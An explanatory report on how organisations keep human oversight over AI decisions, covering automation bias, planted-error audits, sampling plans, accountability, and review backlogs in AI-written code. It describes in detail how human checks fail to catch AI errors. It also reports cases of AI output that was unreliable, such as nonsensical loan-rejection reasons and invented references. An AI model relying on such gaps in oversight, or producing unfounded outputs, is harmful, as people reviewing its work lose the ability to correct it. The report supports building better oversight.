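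In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. She kept her own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where she found no citation supporting the AI, but in only eight of the 23 where she thought a citation did support it.

These doctors had read the sources and judged them one by one, but a genuine source can support a wrong answer. Suppose the retailer's AI refuses a claim for a broken kettle and cites the courier's note that the parcel arrived intact. A clerk can confirm that the AI quoted the note correctly without seeing the customer's photograph of the crack, and so miss that the refusal was wrong.

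Citations were still useful overall. The AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting citation, and on 65.8% of the others, so it made sense for doctors to give supported answers more weight. The alarming result rests on only 23 cases. The doctors also rated the citations themselves, so some may have found a citation convincing because the AI's answer had already persuaded them.

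### Losing the skill to judge

Even a careful reviewer with all the evidence needs to know what a correct decision looks like. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After the doctors had used AI routinely, they found adenomas in 22.4% of unassisted examinations, down from 28.4% before.

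The study compared two periods and didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so a change in the patients could explain some of the drop. Sánchez treats the drop as a signal that needs further research.

People who start work after the AI arrives may never acquire the skill. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 trainee radiologists at two levels of training on invented breast-imaging cases. The odds of automation bias were about 91% lower among the more senior trainees. The size of the effect is very uncertain because the sample was small and the trainees read descriptions instead of scans, but the direction is as expected.

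The retailer can check whether clerks are losing skill by reviewing the 5% of claims they decide without seeing the AI's answer, which comes to 1,500 claims over three months. If experienced staff judge these claims afterwards, they should find about 60 errors at the clerks' original error rate of 4%, and about 90 if the rate has risen to 6%. The retailer should also count recently hired clerks' results separately, because the overall figure could hide a problem among them.

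### What missed errors do to a sampling plan

Under Dodge's plan, staff go back to checking everything when they notice an error, so the errors they miss also reduce how much they check. If the AI's error rate is *p* and the catch rate is *c*, staff see an error rate of only *cp*. The share of outputs they check becomes

*F* = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *cp*)ⁱ)

and uncorrected errors make up *p*(1 − *cF*) of all outputs. The table shows the results for an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, with *i* = 100 and *f* = 1/10. It assumes that reviewers never reject a correct output.

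| Catch rate | Error rate that staff see | Share of outputs checked | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 95% | 0.25% |
| 60% | 3% | 70% | 2.9% |
| 40% | 2% | 46% | 4.1% |
| 20% | 1% | 23% | 4.8% |

Reviewers who catch only 40% of errors let wrong outputs through and also cut back their checks too soon. If they kept checking 95% of outputs, 3.1% of all outputs would still be wrong. But they go back to checking one in ten after recording 100 apparently correct outputs in a row, which takes about 330 checks on average, instead of the 3,400 it would take if they caught every error. The reduced checking raises the share of wrong outputs by another percentage point.

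The retailer's manager would see a log with an error rate of 2%, under the 3% limit. The log would look the same as one from a good AI with perfect reviewers. Checking every claim wouldn't solve the problem, since reviewers who miss 60% of errors would still let 3% of claims go out wrong.

The manager could find out which of the two the retailer has by planting errors and measuring what share of them reviewers catch, as long as the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

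### Where people and AI do well together

In the study of heart readings, clinicians still rejected three-quarters of the wrong diagnoses. The strongest evidence for combining people with AI comes from breast screening. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their scans read with AI support or by two people, the usual method. The AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual method, and their workload was 44% lower. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common in the AI group.

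The review also reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply in experiments where the AI's suggestions were wrong. The two findings are compatible because an AI that is usually right can improve screening overall even if readers are bad at catching its mistakes. The Swedish trial measured the combined performance of the AI and its readers, not how often readers caught the AI's mistakes, so it is evidence for that system and not for human review in general.

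A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined more than 100 experiments across many tasks and found that people working with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Later trials in medicine fit this pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes one by Everett and colleagues in which AI help improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI didn't reliably beat the AI alone.

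Some of that shortfall comes from reviewers rejecting good advice. In another trial that Sánchez reports, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The doctors with access would probably have done better if they had accepted more of its answers. A remedy that only makes reviewers more suspicious could therefore do harm.

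### Feedback

Feedback has the best experimental support. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, 450 people again had a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. Half learned immediately whether each answer was right, and earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct one. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also accepted slightly more of the correct advice (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling correct advice from wrong, not just more suspicious.

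The experiment can't separate the effects of the money and the feedback. People still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. In the sampling plan, if the AI is wrong 5% of the time, raising the catch rate from 20% to 42% would lower the share of errors let through only from 4.8% to 4.0%.

In ordinary work, a clerk who approves a wrong refund rarely finds out. If the organisation plants errors among the refunds she reviews, it already knows the answers and can tell her at once when she misses one. She also encounters errors more often. Copies of real mistakes from past audits are the best material, because clerks could learn to spot crude invented errors without getting better at catching real ones.

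A handful of cases is too few to judge the results. The retailer would need about 100 planted errors before the change and another 100 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 60%.

### Deciding first, and forced pauses

A reviewer who decides before seeing the AI's answer has her own view to compare it with. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study decided first, but they still gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support the AI. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it can't show whether deciding first helped. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors improved whether the AI gave its opinion first or second, and *AI Consilium* doesn't report that either order was better.

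Deciding first also requires the retailer's clerks to make a full decision on every claim. A less laborious option is cognitive forcing, which means designing the software so that people have to think before they can accept an answer, for instance by delaying the answer. Islam and colleagues cite *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that such designs reduced over-reliance on AI but that people rated them as less useful. Managers who choose software by user satisfaction may therefore reject the version that better reduces over-reliance.

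Other evidence on forced thinking is less favourable. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2014 controlled trial, run long before doctors had chatbots, in which cognitive forcing strategies failed to reduce diagnostic bias. Shaw and Nave's second experiment also suggests that extra time alone may not help. People accepted 72.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers when they had 30 seconds for each problem and 74.6% when they had no time limit.

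A pause probably works better if the reviewer has to check something during it. Islam and colleagues suggest making users open a cited source or confirm particular claims against the evidence at the stages where a mistake would do the most harm, but they haven't tested this. The retailer could hide the AI's decision until the clerk has typed in the delivery date from the courier's record, so that the clerk couldn't approve the decision without looking up at least that fact.

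### Access to the facts

Reviewers need the original evidence to find what a summary left out, but having access to it helps little if they don't use it. In Shaw and Nave's study, the question itself contained every fact participants needed, yet most of those who consulted the chatbot still accepted its wrong answers.

Doctors who examine a patient themselves almost always see the evidence firsthand. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in real clinics, where some doctors had a chatbot's help with consultations. The researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes who had this help, and did little better than chance. This is some evidence that the doctors weren't simply copying the AI, but weaker evidence that they caught its errors, because the notes would also look alike if the AI and the doctors mostly agreed.

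### Explanations and training

An AI's explanation may not help a reviewer spot its mistakes. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which deliberately biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Visual explanations of the recommendations didn't remove the harm.

Explanations can also make people accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong. In Chanda and colleagues' study, when doctors were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer 76.9% of the time if they saw a supporting citation and 34.0% if they didn't. When the doctors were right and the AI was wrong, they adopted its answer 65.2% of the time with a citation and 8.0% without one. The gap between adopting right and wrong answers was therefore about 12 percentage points with a citation and 26 without, so the citations seem to have made doctors readier to change their minds,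 but no better at knowing when they should. The retailer should still ask its AI for reasons, because a clerk can check a specific reason against the order record, but it shouldn't count the reasons as evidence that a decision is right.

General training in AI seems to be a weak remedy on its own. The doctors in Pakistan had received it, and bad advice still misled them. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) cites a study of medical decision software in which people with moderate knowledge of AI relied on it too much, while novices and experts were better calibrated. A little training might increase a clerk's confidence faster than her ability to find errors. Looking for errors planted in cases from her own work, then seeing the answers, is closer to the skill she needs.

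Accountability worked better. RAND reports, though only briefly, that automation bias fell when researchers made people accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The effect may depend on what people have to answer for. A clerk who must answer for the accuracy of her decisions has a reason to open the order record. If she must answer only for finishing her queue, she has a reason to approve everything in it, because that is faster.

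## Who answers for a decision the AI shaped

Suppose the retailer's AI wrongly refuses a claim for a broken kettle and a clerk approves the refusal. The clerk is the easiest person to blame, because her name is on the decision. But a vendor built the model, an executive chose to use it for damaged-goods claims, and a manager decided how many claims the clerk must review in a day. Accountability can make people check more carefully, but only if each person answers for something they control.

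### Who controls what

| Party | What they control | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The model, its updates and the sales claims about it | Defects, false claims about performance and changes made without notice |
| Executive who approved the use | Which decisions the AI takes part in, its goals and the number of staff who check it | The evidence behind the approval, and whether the staffing was adequate |
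| Named owner | The AI's level of authority, the audits and the power to suspend it | How often the process goes wrong, and how quickly someone fixes it |
| Reviewer | Whether to approve or reverse a single decision | Checking that case properly, within the time and evidence available |

In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Jerry Caviston, who runs the software company Archive360, argues that a provider may share responsibility for a defect, but that a company can't give an AI agent access to its systems and then blame the vendor. Donna Wilczek of Basware, another software company, offers a general rule: "Accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake." The rule makes sense, even though software companies benefit when responsibility falls on the buyer.

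Suppose the vendor updates the model and its error rate rises from 2% to 5%. Clerks review all 10,000 claims a month and catch 60% of the errors both before and after the update, so the number of wrong decisions they approve rises from 80 a month to 200. Reprimanding the clerks would not address the cause, which is the update. The named owner could suspend the AI the same day.

If an owner needs the executive's permission to suspend the AI, and knows that the executive has promised the board large savings, they are the owner in name only. The executive should then answer for any delay in suspending it.

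Executives should also answer for the goals they set. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* describes an experiment, led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, in which people earned more money for reporting higher die rolls. When they reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. When they delegated the reporting to a machine by moving a dial between accuracy and profit, only 12% asked for honest reports. The dial let them cheat without telling the machine to lie. The most anyone could earn was 60 cents, so the experiment may not predict what executives do when more is at stake. But an executive who tells an AI only to reduce the cost of refunds has also not said how, and shouldn't be able to blame the AI if it refuses valid claims.

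### What the law settles

Courts and regulators mostly hold the organisation that uses the AI responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website had told a passenger they could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline refused to pay and argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but few of them seem likely to accept the airline's argument.

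In 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed, without a court case, to refund the final instalment of a government contract worth about A$440,000 because its report contained invented references and an invented quotation from a judgment. Deloitte had used a language model while preparing the report. The client had paid for Deloitte's work, so it didn't matter to the client whether a person or a model had invented the references.

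The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, took a similar position on English law in a draft statement from early 2026. AI has no legal personality, so it can't be liable, and the ordinary rules of contract and negligence determine which person or company is liable. The statement is guidance and doesn't bind the courts.

The European Union's AI Act also imposes duties before anyone comes to harm. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, must design them so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under a 2026 amendment, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems such as hiring and credit tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already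 covers. The retailer's refund system probably isn't high-risk under the Act.

These rules mostly settle what a company owes outsiders. The company still decides which of its own people should answer for a mistake, and it may well pick the wrong person.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people can take the blame for the failures of automated systems they barely control, which protects the reputation of the technology. Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

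One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve then jammed open and water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so operators had to infer it from a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and turned off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

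Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. The operators had made it worse, but the designers had left out the indicator the operators needed, and the plant's managers had kept the reactor running for weeks after learning of the clogged pipe. Elish's argument rests on a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so it shows how the person nearest an accident can get the blame, but not how often that happens.

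The retailer could easily put a clerk in this position. Suppose a proper check takes four minutes. One clerk can check 120 claims in an eight-hour day, but 330 arrive. An executive who asks her to approve all 330 has in effect decided that nearly two-thirds will go unchecked. If she signs them anyway, the retailer will know who to blame, but customers will be no better protected.

Telling people that they are responsible for a decision doesn't ensure that they will step in when the AI gets it wrong. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of self-driving cars in which people said they accepted responsibility when operating one, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong. People who trusted the car more were less likely to stay aware enough to do so.

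### Answering for results or for method

A person can be accountable for whether her decision was right (outcome accountability) or for how she reached it (process accountability), for example whether she opened the order record and looked at the photographs.

Psychologists have studied accountability for process and for outcomes for decades, mostly without AI. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and found that accountability can reduce people's biases, have no effect on them or make them worse. In earlier experiments, process accountability tended to work better. People who had to answer for outcomes thought in less complex ways and were more likely to persist with a failing choice to justify what they had already spent on it.

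Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, point out that most of those experiments lasted a single session and used stable tasks with known answers. They randomly assigned more than 1,000 people in a forecasting tournament to answer for their results, their reasoning, both or neither. Over ten months, the forecasters could make predictions on up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Forecasters who had to answer for something were more accurate than those who didn't. Those who answered for results were more accurate than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But people who answered for their reasoning shared more useful knowledge, which made other forecasters more accurate.

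Forecasters learned how each question turned out, so they could find out which methods worked. Clerks rarely get that feedback.

The evidence on automation is also mixed. Accountability reduced automation bias in research that RAND summarised. Chang and colleagues cite a flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people improvised better during periods of change when they were accountable for outcomes than when they were accountable for the process they followed. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 80% or 60% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who had to account for their performance.

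Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference, but pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation. Careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that making pilots feel accountable would improve checking. The study does suggest that an organisation shouldn't expect much from having experienced staff sign an extra form.

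### Why rare errors change the answer

Outcome accountability gives a reviewer little reason to check when errors are rare. Suppose the AI gets 2% of claims wrong, the clerk would catch 60% of those errors if she checked, and the retailer audits one claim in ten. Checking a claim saves her from a reprimand only if the AI was wrong, she would have noticed and the audit happens to include that claim. The chance of all three is

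0.02 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.0012

or 0.12%. A four-minute check is therefore worth her while only if she would do more than 4/0.0012 minutes of work to avoid a reprimand, which is about 56 hours.

Now suppose the auditors ask whether she opened the order record and the photographs. If she skips that step, she has a one in ten chance of a reprimand, whether or not the AI was right. Checking is worthwhile if she would do more than 40 minutes of work (4/0.1) to avoid a reprimand.

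*Delegation and Verification under AI*, a theoretical paper, reaches the related conclusion that when employers judge workers by outcomes, some workers will rationally delegate too much and check too little, and that tiny differences in skill can produce sharply different behaviour. In the retailer's case, suppose each clerk would do 4,000 minutes of work to avoid a reprimand. A clerk who would catch 51% of errors would find checking worthwhile and check every claim, while one who would catch 49% would check none. Real clerks don't calculate like this, and many check out of habit or pride. But the incentive still discourages the weaker checkers, who need the practice, from checking at all.

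Under process accountability, a clerk can still open the photographs without looking at them. Planted errors help with this. If the retailer planted errors in another 2% of claims and counted every miss, the 56 hours would fall to about five, even without a rule about opening the evidence. Reviewers should probably answer for both the evidence they opened and their catch rate on planted errors.

The named owner should answer mainly for outcomes, because over 10,000 claims a month luck mostly averages out and the owner can try different ways to reduce the error rate. But a large loss on one unusual claim is a poor reason to punish an owner who tested the AI properly and acted on the audits.

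### How accountability produces defensive approval

People tend to tell their boss what they know the boss wants to hear. *Accountability*, a summary of work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, describes a 1983 study in which people had to justify their views to someone else. Those who knew whether that person was liberal or conservative moved their stated positions towards that person's, and their thinking became no more complex. Those who didn't know kept their positions and thought in more complex ways, apparently to prepare for objections from either side. In another of Tetlock's studies, about a murder trial, accountability improved how people handled the evidence only if they knew before seeing it that they would be held accountable.

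The pattern also appears outside student experiments. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability could make them emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

A clerk whose manager has publicly championed the AI knows which answer is welcome. If she must justify every reversal to that manager, she will probably reverse fewer decisions. The retailer should tell clerks in advance that someone with no stake in the AI will examine a random sample of their decisions, including the approvals. (Banks seek similar independence in the people who criticise their models, under the name effective challenge.)

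Poland's public employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories that determined what help they got, according to People Managing People, which draws on a technical brief by the European Data Protection Supervisor. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but they had heavy caseloads and too little training, and nobody had told them when a change was justified. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because each one drew attention from higher up, whereas advisers did not have to explain accepting a wrong category.

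### Calling the AI an employee

Some companies give their AI agents names, job titles and places on the organisation chart. The consulting firm BCG, which sells advice on AI, studied the effects with Emma Wiles of Boston University. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23% said their company already listed AI agents on its charts. In the experiment that followed, managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents that contained errors. Managers in the same field got the same documents, but the researchers told each manager that the drafts came from either an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex.

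*Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, BCG's account of research by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when the researchers described the AI as an employee. The managers also assigned 9 percentage points less accountability to individuals and 8 points more to the AI.

That account leaves out that, as Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant overall. The large drop appeared only among managers whose companies already had AI employees. A March 2026 draft of *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) puts the fall at 16%, on a score that counts both missed errors and false alarms. The catch rate alone fell from about 37% to 30%, a drop of about a fifth, close to BCG's 18%.

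If this subgroup made up 23% of the 813 managers in the analysis, it had only about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each description of the author. The evidence that the description shifted accountability more in this subgroup than elsewhere also falls short of the usual 5% significance level. Wiles and colleagues found no sign that company size, industry or managers' use of AI could explain the pattern. The result is plausible, but it needs repeating before anyone treats 18% as a general effect of giving an AI a name.

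The same managers also asked for a second reviewer more often, in about 72% of cases against 50% when they thought a tool had written the documents. Matthew Kropp of BCG calls this "passing the buck" in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026). But the experiment paid managers for requesting a second review if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and penalised them if they had caught more. The average manager in this subgroup had caught well under half. By the draft's own measure, describing the AI as an employee made these managers better at deciding when to ask for help, though they caught fewer errors themselves.

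Across the whole sample, managers who thought a tool had drafted the documents caught about 41% of the errors, so reviewers at a company that drops the job titles will still miss more than half.

Still, organisations have little reason to keep the titles, since describing the AI as an employee made managers no keener to adopt it. In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles advises that "every agent is owned by a person", who answers for it if it does something wrong. That works whatever the AI is called, provided the person has the power to stop it.

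### Defending decisions made by an AI

Some employees have to defend an AI's decisions without being able to change them. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) describes a field study covering banking, recruitment and biotechnology. In one part, researchers followed a large German bank from 2019 to 2025. An AI decided every loan application, and loan officers had to explain its decisions to customers but couldn't override them.

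The AI gave the officers a few bullet points for each rejection. Some made little sense, such as an "unstable financial situation" for a customer with a steady income and no open loans. Officers didn't want to admit they were confused, because customers expected them to be experts. So they did what the researchers call masking and gave familiar reasons instead, such as a weak credit history or stricter income requirements because of inflation, even when the AI had used different rules.

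Customers were often confused because the reasons didn't fit their finances, and some moved to another bank. The study doesn't show how many moved for that reason, or whether honest explanations would have kept them. False reasons do harm even when the customer believes them. Someone who thinks a weak credit history caused the rejection may spend a year improving it, and won't challenge the rule the AI actually applied. The bank also loses a chance to learn that its AI has misjudged someone, because the customer is disputing the wrong reason.

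At a global consumer goods company that the researchers studied between 2018 and 2022, by contrast, internal recruiters enthusiastically adopted an AI that predicted how well candidates would suit a job. The researchers found that people's responses depended largely on whom they answered to and whom they had to convince. The two cases differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show that the power to override explains the different responses.

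The bank's officers were answering for decisions they didn't control, like the operators in Elish's examples. An organisation that leaves such decisions entirely to an AI should let its staff tell customers so, give them the AI's actual reason, and pass their objections to someone who can change the result. If nobody can turn the AI's reason into an explanation that makes sense, the organisation should tell the named owner, because it has learned something about the AI.

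### Records that make accountability real

A named owner can answer for an AI only if there is a record of what the organisation knew and when. The record should start with who approved the AI's current level of authority, for which decisions, on which version of the model and after which test results. It should also include the acceptance criterion set before the test. ITPro adds that organisations should test how quickly they can withdraw an AI's authority. That test would also show whether the owner has the power to withdraw it.

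The second part covers individual cases, and for each one the retailer should keep the AI's decision, the evidence the clerk opened, her own decision and any later correction. Kaan Esendemir, an enterprise architect interviewed by People Managing People, says that when someone overrules an AI, companies usually save the final outcome but often don't record the disagreement. A retailer that did this would know that it had paid a claim, but not that the clerk had overruled the AI's decision to refuse it.

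How often people overrule an AI doesn't, on its own, show whether they are checking its work. In the ITPro article, Janet Bastiman of the software company Napier AI calls an override rate near zero a red flag, and Daria Hvizdalova of Make, another software company, suspects rubber-stamping when people approve 99% of what an AI proposes. But if the AI is wrong 1% of the time, perfect reviewers will approve exactly 99%. People Managing People reports an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of repeated domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendation 95% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show whether the police were checking the recommendations either.

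Comparing the override rate with the error rate from blind audits is more informative. Suppose the audits show that the AI got 2% of the month's 10,000 claims wrong, or 200, and the log contains 30 overrides. Even if every override was correct, the clerks caught at most 30 of the 200 errors, or 15%. With 200 overrides the limit rises to 100%, but the clerks could still have caught none of the errors, because every override could have reversed a correct decision. So the retailer also needs experienced staff to judge a sample of the overrides without knowing which decision was the AI's and which was the clerk's.

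The log can discourage clerks from overruling the AI. If a clerk has to write a paragraph to overrule the AI but only click a button to agree, she has a reason to agree, as the Polish advisers did. The retailer could ask for the same short note on a random share of approvals, and keep the log away from whoever sets her bonus. When an override turns out to be wrong, her manager should treat it as an ordinary mistake. If clerks learn that overruling the AI gets them into trouble, the log will soon show few overrides, and the retailer won't be able to tell whether that is because the AI has improved.

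## What checking costs, and the pressures against it

A clerk needs about four minutes to check one of the AI's decisions properly, which costs the retailer $2. For some claims, the check costs more than it saves by preventing errors. Even when a check is worth the money, people often have reasons to skip it, such as a target based only on the number of finished claims or a boss who dislikes hearing that the AI is wrong.

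### When a check pays for itself

A check saves money only if the AI was wrong and the reviewer notices. If *p* is the AI's error rate, *c* the catch rate, *L* the loss from a wrong decision and *v* the cost of a check, checking pays when

*pcL* > *v*

With an error rate of 2% and a catch rate of 40%, one check in 125 finds an error (0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008). At $2 a check, the retailer spends $250 for every error it finds, so checking pays only if an error costs more than $250. Ordinary refund errors cost $50, so checking all 10,000 claims would prevent $4,000 of losses a month at a cost of $20,000.

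The table shows how large the loss from an error must be to justify a $2 check.

| AI's error rate | Catch rate of 20% | Catch rate of 40% | Catch rate of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,000 | $500 | $333 |
| 2% | $500 | $250 | $167 |
| 5% | $200 | $100 | $67 |
| 10% | $100 | $50 | $33 |

The answer can differ from claim to claim. If 500 claims a month concern expensive goods, where a wrong decision costs $1,000, checking those alone would cost $1,000 and prevent $4,000 of losses. As with the acceptance criterion, the retailer should count its customers' losses as well as its own.

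The rule also assumes that reviewers never reverse a correct decision. The careful reviewer in the first example caught 60% of errors but also reversed 2% of correct decisions. She did more good than harm when the AI got 5% of claims wrong. If the AI got only 2% of 10,000 claims wrong, she would correct 120 errors and introduce 196, so her checks would do more harm than good even if they were free.

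### How long to look

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats the length of a check as something the reviewer chooses. In his model, the first minutes find the most. After *V* minutes, the chance of having found an error that is there is

1 − e^(−*V*/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Another minute is worth spending only while the losses it is likely to prevent exceed a minute of work. In Lijo's example, κ is five minutes, repairing an error takes ten, and an error that slips through costs someone 600 minutes later on. The reviewer should stop once the chance that an undetected error remains has fallen to 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%.

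Checking takes about 12 minutes if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and about four minutes if it is wrong 2% of the time. In both cases, 0.85% of the finished work contains an error. A better AI therefore saves time without making the work more accurate, until its error rate drops below 0.85% and checking stops being worthwhile.

Misjudging the AI's reliability wastes time, and overestimating it wastes more than underestimating it. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a reviewer who believes it is ten times better than that finishes each task about 12 minutes sooner, but the organisation loses 33.5 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the errors she missed. If she believes it is ten times worse, she wastes only seven minutes. A manager who measures only how quickly reviewers finish would still prefer the overconfident reviewer.

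Lijo tested part of this model on AI reviewers checking AI-written briefs. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none. The experiment was small and involved no people, so the model is still largely untested in office work.

When checking costs too much, people may have good reason to trust an AI's output unchecked or ignore it altogether. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), a theoretical paper, compares these two options with checking. Say a correct answer is worth $50 to a manager, acting on a wrong one costs her $50, and a check always reveals the truth. If a check costs $10, checking is her best choice whenever she thinks the answer is between 20% and 80% likely to be right. If it costs $30, checking is never her best choice. She should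 trust the answer if she thinks it is more likely right than wrong, and otherwise ignore it.

An organisation can spend less by checking only the outputs most likely to be wrong, provided it can identify them. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four models on six kinds of financial document work. When the tool gave no confidence ratings, reviewers had no basis for choosing what to skip, so they had to check everything. When the tool had to cite its sources and rate its confidence, checking 49% of the output kept the remaining errors within 1% in 17 of 20 cases. Adding a step in which the model checked its own work reduced the share that reviewers had to check to 44%, but took nearly twice as long again and met the 1% limit in only 16 cases.

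Those figures are probably optimistic. Most of the documents were artificial and cleaner than real ones, and the study counts every error in the reviewed share as caught. On summaries of real company filings, the models' confidence was barely better than chance at separating correct outputs from incorrect ones. For ordinary refunds, checking 49% would still cost the retailer $9,800 a month, more than twice the $4,000 of losses that checking everything would prevent.

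### Why sampling is still worth paying for

The retailer can apply the cost rule only if it knows the AI's error rate, which it learns by checking claims. If it followed the rule literally, it would stop checking $50 claims and could no longer measure the error rate on them. In the 1980s W. Edwards Deming, a statistician who advised manufacturers, gave factories a similar rule, which was to inspect everything or nothing, depending on how the cost of inspection compares with the cost of letting a defect through. He assumed that the factory continuously monitored the process. Without monitoring, a factory that had stopped inspecting would not know when to start again.

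The retailer's 1,000 random checks a month cost $2,000 and prevent about $400 of losses, so it spends a net $1,600 or so a month on evidence about the AI's error rate. If that rate doubled from 2% to 4%, the retailer would lose another $10,000 every month until someone noticed. A year of sampling has a net cost of about $19,200, which the retailer would recover if sampling ended one such episode two months sooner.

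An organisation that starts with no evidence has to do more checking. In Lijo's example, it would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the AI's error rate was below 0.85%. Each check can look wasteful on its own, but together they justify leaving other drafts unchecked.

### When output outruns review

AI can multiply the amount of work that needs checking faster than an organisation can find people to check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed field evidence. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. (A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it.) The researchers followed 802 developers and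 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

Output per developer roughly doubled in the tenth month. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a person's written comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%.

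People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew roughly ninefold, because the total volume tripled and the unreviewed share rose from 11% to 32%. The missing comments are weaker evidence than the missing reviews, because someone who approves without commenting may still have read the code carefully.

He and colleagues looked for damage and found little. They describe the share of pull requests that the company merged as essentially flat, although it slipped from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. One explanation is that many of the lost reviews weren't catching many problems, in which case the cost rule would support dropping them. Another is that the harm is slow or hard to see. Merge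 rates are a weaker sign of quality once review becomes lenient, and none of these measures covers outages or code that becomes harder to maintain. The researchers conclude only that quality didn't suddenly drop.

Open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and its reviews, show a similar pattern. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written pull requests. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews. The typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which suggests a backlog. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient overall. But the AI tools received updates during those months, and if their code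 improved, approving more of it was reasonable.

The pressure seems greatest where one person runs many AI agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The review rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. For people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to about 40% among projects active throughout.

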